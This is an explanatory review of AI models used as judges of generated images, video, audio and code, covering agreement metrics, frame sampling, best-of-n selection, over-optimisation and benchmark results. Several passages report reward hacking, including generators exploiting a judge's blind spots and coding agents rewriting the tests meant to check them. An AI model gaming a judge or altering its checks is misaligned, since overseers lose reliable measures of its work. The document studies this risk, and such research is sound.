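# AI models as judges of images, audio, video and long code

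## Why models are asked to check these outputs, and how a judge works

A model judge is an AI model that scores, compares, accepts or rejects the output of another AI model, the generator. Judges first became common for short written answers, and developers now also use them for images, audio, video, and software changes that span many files. Some judges are general-purpose chat models that follow written instructions, while others are trained only to give scores. A vision-language judge takes in images or video frames together with text, and an audio-language judge takes in audio together with text.

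Developers use AI judges because human review of these outputs can be slow, and its quality can be poor. A faster reviewer saves time but does little to improve quality.

### Slow review and poor review

Even skilled annotators need time to watch a video. For *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark of models that generate driving footage, ten annotators rated videos for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour. Each annotation took two minutes and eight seconds on average, and the 26,808 scoring records took more than 930 hours. Annotators for *NarrLV* (2025), which tests longer videos, needed three to six minutes per video, and three of them had to judge each pair. Work that requires expertise takes even more effort. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used 90 trained annotators to find physical errors in generated clips.

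Human judgments can be affordable for a single study but too slow for training a model. *SLVMEval* (2026) paid 736 crowd workers about 2,685 US dollars for 3,793 comparisons of long videos, roughly 70 cents each. But a generator in training produces new outputs at every step, and crowd workers cannot judge them before the next step begins. Help from a model makes human labeling faster, but not fast enough to remove this limit. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), five annotators needed two days to label 150 generated videos from scratch and one day to correct labels that a model had proposed.

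Code is also hard for people to check. Someone reviewing a patch (a proposed change to a codebase) must understand the surrounding code as well as the changed lines. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialist knowledge required. The load is also growing in teams that use AI heavily, where review time per pull request (the request to have a patch reviewed and merged) rose 91%, according to telemetry from more than 10,000 developers cited in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026).

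Spending more hours on human review does not necessarily improve its quality. Tired reviewers lose concentration and miss things. Reviewers also disagree, sometimes to a surprising degree. In *SoliReward* (2025), five annotators had a raw agreement of 54.67% when they compared generated videos in pairs, and 77.33% when they gave each video a yes-or-no label by itself. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people chose the better of two videos, with no option of a tie. Their mean agreement was 66.9%, where coin tosses would give 50%. One of the seven went through all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. Carelessness therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and much of the rest probably reflects differences in what people value.

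Training and checklists seem to help. The 15 annotators for *VideoScore2* (2025) first practised on examples. In two trials of 30 videos, their scores on a five-point scale were all within one point of each other for 80% to 97% of the videos, depending on which quality they were rating. This test is more lenient than requiring an exact match, so these figures are not directly comparable with the lower ones above.

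If the only problem with human review is that it is slow, a judge that quickly reproduces human verdicts solves it. Imitation works less well when the human verdicts are poor, because a judge trained on ratings from people who overlook a flaw will probably miss it too. When raters split evenly, there is no single verdict to imitate.

### Origins

Developers used automatic measures long before they used models as judges. For images and video, standard formulas compare the output with a reference picture pixel by pixel. Inbasekar and colleagues point out that this gives good scores to blurry results that are mathematically close to the reference. For code, developers can run tests, but someone has to write them and set up the environment. Text similarity measures need a reference answer, usually from an expert. None of these methods works well when many different outputs could satisfy the request.

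Models began judging outputs as part of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In December 2022, researchers at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a language model replaced people in comparing outputs for harmlessness. The following year, Zheng and colleagues gave grading text with a language model its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. According to *Planner Matters!* (2026), they found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

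Research on model judges extended to images in February 2024, when *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on material from 14 datasets. The models mostly judged written answers about an image. A few months later, *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested models as judges of generated images. Research on judging code grew over the same years. He and colleagues counted one study of model judges in software engineering from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. By then, *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had put text, images, video, audio and 3D objects into a single format: a prompt, two outputs, a criterion, and the output that people preferred under that criterion.

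### From instruction to verdict

He and colleagues describe a judge as a function, which in words comes to:

judge(type of evaluation, criteria, item, reference) → (result, explanation, feedback)

The judge usually receives the generator's instruction, the output, and a rubric that lists the criteria and how much each one counts. It may also receive a reference, such as a known correct solution. It then produces a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read, and may add an explanation and feedback.

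Inbasekar and colleagues use an elaborate procedure. A model first reads the prompt for a video and writes ten questions for each of up to 16 qualities, including smooth motion, physical mechanics and lighting. Each question has a scale on which 1 means major failure, 3 passable and 5 flawless. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the questions and frames from the video, and answers each question with a whole-number score and a short justification. A program then averages the scores. The judge never receives the original prompt, because the questions already contain its requirements.

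Other judges work with much less. Zhang and colleagues asked theirs whether the behaviour in a video looked physically realistic, and required one of two labels and a confidence from 0 to 100. Shen and colleagues let their code judge reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Complaints about style went into the feedback but could not change the verdict. They also counted a reply in the wrong format as a failure to accept the patch.

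A pointwise judge scores one output by itself, a pairwise judge chooses the better of two, and some judges rank a larger batch. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses these three forms. Pointwise scores can reveal when every candidate is bad, but they can also bunch together. In the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* tests, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini gave scores of around 4 out of 5 most of the time and seldom a 1 or a 2, which makes outputs hard to tell apart.

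Pairwise judging makes a judge choose between two outputs, but it doesn't show whether the winner is any good, and the order of presentation can affect the result. To account for this order effect, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed their judges every pair of text answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Each of the five judges was consistent across the two orders for 78.5% to 89.4% of the pairs.

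Researchers can convert one form into the other. Two pointwise scores yield a preference once the gap between them exceeds some threshold. In the other direction, the Bradley–Terry model turns many pairwise results into a ranking by assigning each generator a strength *p*, such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

A program then looks for the strengths that best fit the observed wins and losses.

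### Four uses of a verdict

The verdict can serve as a training signal, and a judge in this role is a reward model. Jin and colleagues trained one of theirs with the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the strength *p* by e^*r*, where *r* is the score that the model gives. The training loss for a pair is

−log [ e^*r*(chosen) / (e^*r*(chosen) + e^*r*(rejected)) ],

which shrinks as the score of the output that people chose rises above the score of the one they rejected. Human effort goes into the pairs: the video reward model of *Reward Lightning* (2026) drew on 64,390 of them, rated by five professional annotators. After that the reward model can score any number of new outputs without further human work.

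A developer can also leave the generator as it is, have it produce several candidates, and keep the one the judge selects. A benchmark combines verdicts on many outputs into one score per generator and lists the scores in a table for buyers and researchers. The last use is to check outputs before release, when a single verdict decides whether an output goes forward. In Trust My Bot, a system for running coding agents, a model reviews every code change before it can go through.

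Different errors matter for each of these uses. A benchmark can still be accurate with many wrong verdicts if they cancel out in the average. Errors don't cancel out in a gate, because each false acceptance, meaning a bad output that the judge passes, lets a defect through. Selection among candidates depends most on how accurately the judge rates the outputs it scores highest. Training pushes the generator toward whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake.

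### What the judge receives

Language models process their input as tokens, which for text are words or parts of words. An encoder divides an image into a grid of small squares, called image patches, and converts them into tokens that the language model processes alongside the text. When Jin and colleagues trained the reward model described above, they kept its vision and audio encoders fixed and changed only the language model and the part that outputs the score. Such training can change how a judge weighs the details it receives, but it cannot recover details that the encoder discarded. Older scorers, the best known of which is CLIP, skip the written analysis and output a number for how well an image matches a text.

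Most of a video's frames never reach the judge. Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, and Google Cloud's *Video understanding* page lists a default of 70 tokens per frame for some of them. At those settings, the judge would receive eight of the 240 frames in an eight-second clip shot at 30 frames per second, or 560 tokens. A glitch that lasts a fifth of a second and occurs at a random moment has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Newer Gemini models also have a mode that lets them move along the timeline and raise the frame rate or resolution where the request requires it.

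Researchers can choose the frames themselves. Inbasekar and colleagues supplied 32 frames spread over the whole clip to judge qualities such as composition, and 16 to judge whether people and objects stayed the same. For motion and flicker, they took every fifth frame from the first 60, about two seconds of video. Their clips ran for five to eight seconds, so a jerk in the fourth second would not count against smooth motion. They left sound out of the evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues removed it from their videos.

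An audio encoder can convert a recording into tokens, as an image encoder does with a picture, or another program can turn the recording into a transcript or description for a judge that handles only text. A transcript keeps the words but loses the tone of voice, the background noise and most of the timing. Text can also replace an image. In one of the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* tests, the judge received a detailed description of the picture instead of the picture itself.

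A code judge may receive only the diff (the list of added and deleted lines), in which case it cannot check whether a function elsewhere depends on the old behaviour. At the other extreme, Shen and colleagues gave their judge the problem description and the whole repository with the patch applied, and let it read files, run commands and write its own tests. They withheld the official fix and the tests that determined the correct label, and cut off internet access so it could not look up the answer.

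### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge makes the same choice as people. Accuracy depends on the available options. On average across the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* datasets, GPT-4V matched human choices in 77.3% of comparisons without ties and 63.6% when ties were allowed.

Accuracy also flatters a judge when one answer is much more common than the other, since two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

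κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generating an image from several reference pictures, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 85.3% of checklist decisions, but its kappa was 0.642. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two raters.

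Researchers compare scores using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau, in its simplest form, is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With nine generators there are 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the rankings disagree on two of them. Correlations don't change if one judge scores everything lower by the same amount. In the *WORLDJEN* study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored videos about one point lower than Gemini 3 Flash, but both judges put the six generators in the same order.

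When each output is simply good or bad, two rates matter. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A judge that passes everything has a J of 0, even if 95% of the outputs are good and its accuracy is 95%. Zhang and colleagues compute J from acceptances instead of rejections, as the share of real videos that a judge calls realistic minus the share of flawed generated videos that it calls realistic. If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random good output scores higher than a random bad one, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

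Each measure can apply to single outputs (instance-level agreement) or to whole generators (system-level agreement). *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), for example, computes system-level agreement by averaging each judge's error counts for each generator and then correlating the averages.

### A correct ranking from unreliable verdicts

Results at the two levels can differ widely. Suppose that three generators, A, B and C, each answer the same 100 prompts, and people compare the outputs in pairs. The judge disagrees with people in 40% of the comparisons, whichever generator they preferred.

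| Pair | People prefer the first | Judge prefers the first | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 40 |
| B and C | 70 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 40 |
| A and C | 80 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 40 |

In the first row, the judge agrees with 42 of the 70 human votes for A and wrongly picks A in 12 of the 30 cases where people voted for B, so it votes for A 54 times. It ranks A above B and B above C, as people do, so Kendall's tau is 1. Yet 120 of its 300 verdicts are wrong, and its kappa is below 0.2 for every pair.

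The ranking stays correct only because the errors are spread evenly. If all 40 errors in the first row were on comparisons where people preferred A, perhaps because the judge is biased towards the colours that B uses, accuracy would still be 60%. But A would win only 30 of the 100 comparisons, and B would rank first. Adding more prompts would not fix this, because a consistent bias does not average out.

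Real judges show both patterns. The *WORLDJEN* judge ranked six video generators in the same order as people did, a Spearman correlation of 1.0. When Inbasekar and colleagues fitted weights to its scores to predict human votes, the predictions were right for 62.6% of 1,043 votes on new prompts. They interpret the perfect correlation as agreement on three broad tiers, because the order within the tiers was not statistically secure. Han and Kim compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of text answers from nine systems. Two judges with kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 ranked the systems almost as people did, with a tau of 0.89, while a third, with a kappa of 0.05, had a tau of 0.17. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that a judge's single verdicts are right, and a low kappa does not settle whether its ranking is sound.

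### Agreement among people as the yardstick

Two people agreed 66.9% of the time on the *WORLDJEN* videos, so an accuracy of 63% is not far from what another person would achieve, though it would be poor on a task where people almost always agree. Careful studies therefore report how often people agree with each other as well as how often the judge agrees with them, preferably for each quality separately. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the judge came close to human consistency on whether an image fitted its prompt, but fell short on visual defects such as unreadable text, which it penalised less than people did.

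Agreement between human raters is a benchmark for a judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose that each rater independently picks the more popular video of a pair with probability *q*. Two raters then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², while a judge that always names the more popular video agrees with a single rater with probability *q*. Agreement of 66.9% between raters corresponds to a *q* of about 0.79. An ideal judge could match single votes up to 79% of the time, though somewhat less if some pairs are easier than others. Han and Kim found something similar. With 25 verdicts per pair of systems, their two best judges reliably reproduced the full human result for 22 of 23 pairs, whereas eight of the pairs needed samples of 50 or more human votes.

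Agreement with people also doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because the raters and the judge may miss the same flaw. Code can be checked more objectively, since a test either passes or fails, but people still have to decide whether the test is fair. Shen and colleagues took labels for 90 patches from existing tests and rechecked each one against written rules. Eleven labels changed, mostly because a test required a detail of the official fix that wasn't in the original request.

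## What theory predicts about an imperfect judge

Some limits of an imperfect judge follow from arithmetic alone. The number of frames a judge receives limits how often it can catch a brief flaw in a video. When a judge picks the best of a generator's outputs, the improvement depends on how closely the judge's scores track quality. The judge's accuracy also limits how many human labels it can replace. Each calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, some of which don't hold in real systems.

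### Flaws that fall between frames

Suppose a judge receives *f* evenly spaced frames per second, and a flaw that begins at a random moment stays visible for *d* seconds. Neighbouring frames are 1/*f* seconds apart, so the flaw covers a fraction *d* × *f* of that gap. The chance that at least one frame lands on it is therefore

P(a sampled frame shows the flaw) = min(1, *d* × *f*).

A flaw lasting 0.2 seconds has a 20% chance of appearing in a sampled frame at one frame per second, 40% at two, and 100% at five. If a developer fixes the number of frames instead of the rate, the chance falls as videos get longer. Spreading 32 frames over eight seconds gives four per second and an 80% chance of showing the flaw. Spreading them over a minute lowers the chance to 11%.

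A judge that samples frames is more likely to be shown at least one flaw when a video has several. At one frame per second, a flaw lasting 0.2 seconds has a 20% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. With three independent flaws of that length, the chance that at least one appears is 49%. If the judge notices only half of the flaws that appear in its frames, its chance of catching any single flaw falls from 20% to 10%.

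Some flaws in a video can only be found by comparing frames. If a cup jumps a metre from one end of a table to the other, every frame still shows an ordinary cup on a table. The judge will almost always receive frames from before and after the jump, but it has to compare them and decide whether the cup could have moved that far in the time between them. At one frame per second, it is hard to tell whether the move is a flaw, because a hand could have moved the cup in that second. Between neighbouring frames of a video shot at 30 frames per second, the same move implies a speed of 30 metres per second, which is clearly wrong. Sampling more frames per second therefore helps rule out innocent explanations, but only if the judge compares the frames.

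A brief reversal of motion is even harder to detect, because the judge needs at least two frames from within the reversal to see its direction. For a reversal of 0.2 seconds, the chance of getting two frames is zero at rates up to five frames per second. It then rises as *d* × *f* − 1, where *d* is the duration in seconds and *f* is the frame rate, and reaches 100% at ten frames per second.

Flaws of this kind are common. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, expert annotators marked the time of each failure to the nearest tenth of a second, and breakdowns of continuity over time were among the most frequent. Changing how frames were sampled did little to improve the judges in that study, so missing frames were probably not their main problem.

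### Choosing the best of several outputs

Keeping the highest-scoring of *n* outputs for the same prompt is called best-of-*n* selection. Assume that score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from their average. An output with a score of *s* then has an expected quality of *r* × *s*. The highest of *n* independent scores is, on average, the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, so

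expected gain in quality = *r* × (expected maximum of *n* draws).

For 16 outputs, the expected maximum is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the output that the judge scores highest improves quality by 1.22 standard deviations if the judge's correlation with quality is 0.69, and by 0.62 if it is 0.35.

Extra candidates are a poor substitute for a better judge. For large *n*, the expected maximum grows only as √(2 ln *n*), an approximation that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses in its proofs. The expected maximum for 1,000 candidates is 3.24, so the weaker judge would gain 1.13 standard deviations by choosing among them, still less than the better judge gains with 16.

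The correlation that matters is the one among outputs for the same prompt. Studies often pool outputs from many prompts, and a judge can then do well just by giving higher scores on easy prompts. That doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured the difference on patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The AUC was 0.79 when outputs from all issues were pooled and 0.75 within single issues.

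Many code judges only accept or reject. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case, assuming that attempts at the same task are independent. Let *p* be the share of the generator's outputs that are good, *t* the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and *u* the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The chance that it accepts any given output is *s* = *tp* + *u*(1 − *p*). If a program submits one of the accepted outputs at random, it succeeds with probability

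(*tp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

As *n* grows, the success rate levels off at *tp*/*s*, the share of accepted outputs that are good. For example, a generator might succeed 30% of the time, with a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. Sixteen attempts include a good one 99.7% of the time, but the success rate can never exceed 66%, however many samples are drawn. On harder tasks, where only 5% of attempts are good, the same judge has a ceiling of 19%. Cutting false acceptances raises the ceiling.

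### When the generator can raise the error

A judge's score can be split into true quality plus an error. Choosing the highest score selects for both. If the two parts are independent and normal, the share of the winner's extra score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error),

a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for reward models. This share equals *r*², so it is 48% for the judge with a correlation of 0.69 and 12% for the one with 0.35. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but quality still goes up whenever the score does. Under these assumptions, heavier selection can waste effort but cannot make the outputs worse.

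That changes if the judge makes very large errors on a few outputs. Suppose one output in a hundred has a glossy look that leads the judge to score it above every ordinary output, although its quality is one standard deviation below average. The chance that *n* candidates include no such output is 0.99ⁿ, which gives the last column below.

| Candidates | Expected maximum | Gain, *r* = 0.35 | Gain, *r* = 0.69 | Gain, *r* = 0.69, with 1% overrated outputs |
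|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.13 | 2.24 | −1.00 |

Quality now rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. With 1,000 candidates, the judge almost certainly picks an overrated output, and the result is worse than picking at random. A check against human ratings could easily miss these outputs, because a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

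Training can increase the share of overrated outputs, whereas selection leaves it at 1%. Training rewards any change that raises the judge's error by more than it lowers the quality. For example, if a video generator learns to make everything move less, the judge might add a full point for smoothness while the video loses 0.4 points of real quality. The score rises by 0.6, so training favours the change. The correlation researchers measured before training then no longer describes the outputs the judge is scoring.

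### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975 in work on British monetary policy. The usual wording of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of text answers. They then optimised a generator against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, under both best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning.

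They described the curves with two formulas. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's outputs have shifted from where they started. Then

gold score under best-of-*n* = *d*(α − β*d*),

gold score under reinforcement learning = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and any further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. More training data also helped, although reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

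Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The researchers thought their generators were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, lists manipulation of judges as a known form of reward hacking, along with coding agents rewriting the tests meant to check them.

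Training methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the theory to these methods by fitting the reinforcement-learning formula to them, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much a developer can gain from a given amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested the dependence on *M* with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and the peak gains closely followed √(ln *M*). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), 500 times as much data would increase it by only 40%. The formula also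 suggests that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that going beyond that risks over-optimisation.

These experiments all used text, with one model standing in for human raters. They therefore leave out errors that people and judges share, and the constants would not carry over to images, video or code, but the mechanism should. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compressed version of what people want, in which very different outputs can receive the same score. For example, a video judge that samples frames at fixed times cannot distinguish two videos whose sampled frames are identical, whatever happens in between. Training against such a judge puts no direct pressure on the generator to fix flaws between those frames. Shifting the sampling times at random would restore some of that pressure.

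### How many human labels a judge can replace

When a judge is used only to measure a generator, over-optimisation is less of a concern, but the judge's bias remains, and a better generator can even score lower. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, 80 of which are right. Generators A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets five right and B gets ten. The judge is wrong on all 20, so it marks a generator correct on them only when the generator is also wrong. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal occurs whenever the generators are right on every question that the judge gets right.

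A small set of human labels can correct the bias. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200 other outputs, the judge passes 78% and people pass 70%. The judge's pass rate is eight points too high on this sample, so subtracting eight points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with an alternative that estimates how often the judge errs on good outputs and on bad ones, then uses those error rates to correct the observed pass rate.

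The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is still uncertain because the human sample is small. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can stretch human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge cannot raise this limit. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.33, so 750 labels could do the work of 1,000.

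Their main result is that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator it evaluates. The factor is then at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. To prove this, they write ρ² in terms of the generator's success rate, the judge's agreement with people, and the share of bad outputs that the judge rejects. They then search for the combination that makes ρ² largest.

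An example shows why the limit is so low. A generator produces 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 bad outputs and wrongly rejects 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so about 556 labels could replace 1,000. As the success rate approaches 100%, the best possible factor approaches two.

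Most judges will do worse than this best case. If the judge's 100 mistakes were all false acceptances, it would pass everything and save no labels, despite agreeing with people 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues also consider two-option questions where the generator is right whenever the judge is. In that case, the factor is at most 1.125, which saves at most 11% of labels. Even an accurate judge can therefore save very few labels when measuring a better model, if the two share errors.

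The proof assumes that the human labels are correct, that researchers choose the labelled outputs at random, and that each output is simply good or bad. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give graded scores, though only for prediction-powered inference. A cleverer way of choosing which outputs to label might save somewhat more. In their tests on text benchmarks, the possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two in nearly all cases. The clearest exceptions came when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one.

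### Is checking easier than making?

The limit of one half does not apply if a judge is better at checking outputs than the generator is at making them. There is good reason to expect this for some tasks, because a judge can reject an output after finding a single flaw, whereas the generator has to get everything right. A judge may also have help that the generator lacked, such as a reference solution, a way to run the code, or training on many examples of the flaw.

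Dorner and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the savings from this advantage. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the factor is at most four, and if it makes a tenth as many, at most 20. The actual savings can be much smaller. In the example with 100 bad outputs, a judge that caught them all but raised 50 false alarms would have a factor of 2.7 rather than four.

To escape the theorem's limit, a judge must agree with people more often than a rule that passes everything, which agrees with them exactly as often as the generator succeeds. This gets harder as generators improve. If a generator succeeds 95% of the time, a judge with 95% agreement can still save at most half of the labels. If the generator usually fails, the judge must instead beat a rule that rejects everything.

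Better generators may also make judging harder, if their remaining mistakes look more convincing. Iyengar found that tests on three coding benchmarks wrongly accepted a larger share of the bad programs from more capable generators. For judges that give a score, Iyengar attributes this rise to the pass mark, so resetting it for each generator could offset the rise.

Checking is also less of an advantage when accepting an output than when rejecting one. A single flaw is enough to reject an output, but accepting it safely means looking everywhere a flaw could be. Suppose that half of a generator's videos contain a single flaw lasting 0.2 seconds, and that a judge recognises every flaw it sees and never raises a false alarm. If the judge sees one frame per second, it catches only 20% of the flawed videos, and 44% of the videos it passes are flawed. It agrees with people 60% of the time, which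 is more than the generator's 50% success rate, so the limit of one half does not apply. Yet it could save only 11% of the human labels. At five frames per second, the same judge would make no mistakes.

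## Comparing judges with human raters on images and video

The most common way to test a judge is to have people assess the same outputs and count how often the two agree. For images and video, agreement depends mainly on what is being judged. On narrow questions, such as whether a certain event happens in a video, judges gave the same answer as people 79% to 87% of the time in recent studies. When choosing the better of two outputs, the best judges agreed with people about three times in four. On physical errors and small body movements, judges did little better than guessing.

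### Choosing between images

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), an early benchmark, contains 5,211 pairs of answers annotated by experts. The two best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the better answer 72% of the time, and most models did poorly on reasoning and safety. The answers were texts about images, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models judge generated images.

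The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists four criteria in *MJ-BENCH*, the 2024 benchmark for judges of generated images: fit between text and image, safety, image quality and social bias. Small scoring models did better than open vision-language judges on fit and image quality, while vision-language judges did better on safety and bias.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a later, harder test with four tasks of 1,000 pairs each. Three tasks compare generated material: images made from a text prompt, edited images, and answers that mix text with images. The fourth compares solutions to visual reasoning problems.

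For the first three tasks, the researchers had nine models compare the two outputs in each pair, in both orders, and removed the pair as easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers discarded pairs on which the annotators differed widely or had no clear preference, which left about half. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human choice, where guessing would give 50%.

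| Judge | Images from text | Image editing | Text with images | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |

Visual reasoning was the hardest task for most judges, and GPT-4o, which many older benchmarks use as their judge, barely beat chance on it. Gemini 3 Pro did best on that task and worst on images generated from text. Its accuracy also varied within tasks. It agreed with people on 84.6% of image edits that mainly added text, but only 68.5% of those that combined several pictures.

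The annotators agreed with each other on 95.6% of the pairs that remained in the three generation tasks. That figure is high partly because the disputed pairs had been removed, so it overstates how consistent people are on ordinary outputs. Removing those pairs also makes the judges' errors harder to attribute to close calls, because people clearly preferred one output in the pairs that remained. Removing the easy pairs, on which the nine models were almost unanimous, lowers the judges' accuracy. In a check on about 400 pairs, the models' consensus matched the human label on 88.3% of the easy pairs and 73.5% of the rest.

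Small scoring models had lost the advantage they showed in *MJ-BENCH*. On images generated from text, CLIPScore was right 51.0% of the time, close to chance, and the best specialised scorer, HPSv3, reached 60.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with no special training as a judge, reached 64.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several scorers were trained on images from much older generators and judge newer ones poorly. Training on human preferences still helped. EditReward, built on a small Qwen model, scored 67.2% on edits of single images, compared with 57.8% for the Qwen model without that training.

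### Selecting among outputs from one generator

A developer who keeps the best of several outputs, or trains a generator on a judge's scores, needs a judge that can compare outputs from the same generator. Judges are less accurate on these pairs than on pairs from different generators. In text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. On answers that mix text and images, GPT-5's accuracy was 82.1% for pairs from different generators and 69.4% for pairs from the same one. Overall accuracy across both kinds of pair therefore overstates how well a judge will perform in selection or training.

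Using judges to select outputs still worked in a small test. Hu and colleagues generated eight candidates per prompt and had different judges pick one by knockout tournament. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, rose from 32% to 45%. The image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on another benchmark. Judges that agreed more with people in the main comparison also tended to select better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator.

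However, choosing among eight candidates does little to expose a judge's weaknesses, and the human comparisons mostly use outputs that nobody has optimised against the judge. Good agreement with human raters on such outputs therefore cannot show that a judge is safe to use as a reward model.

Taking the majority of nine verdicts from the same judge raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by only about one percentage point, and that of the Qwen3-VL models not at all. If most errors had been random, they should have partly cancelled out, so the small gain suggests that the judges mostly repeat the same mistakes.

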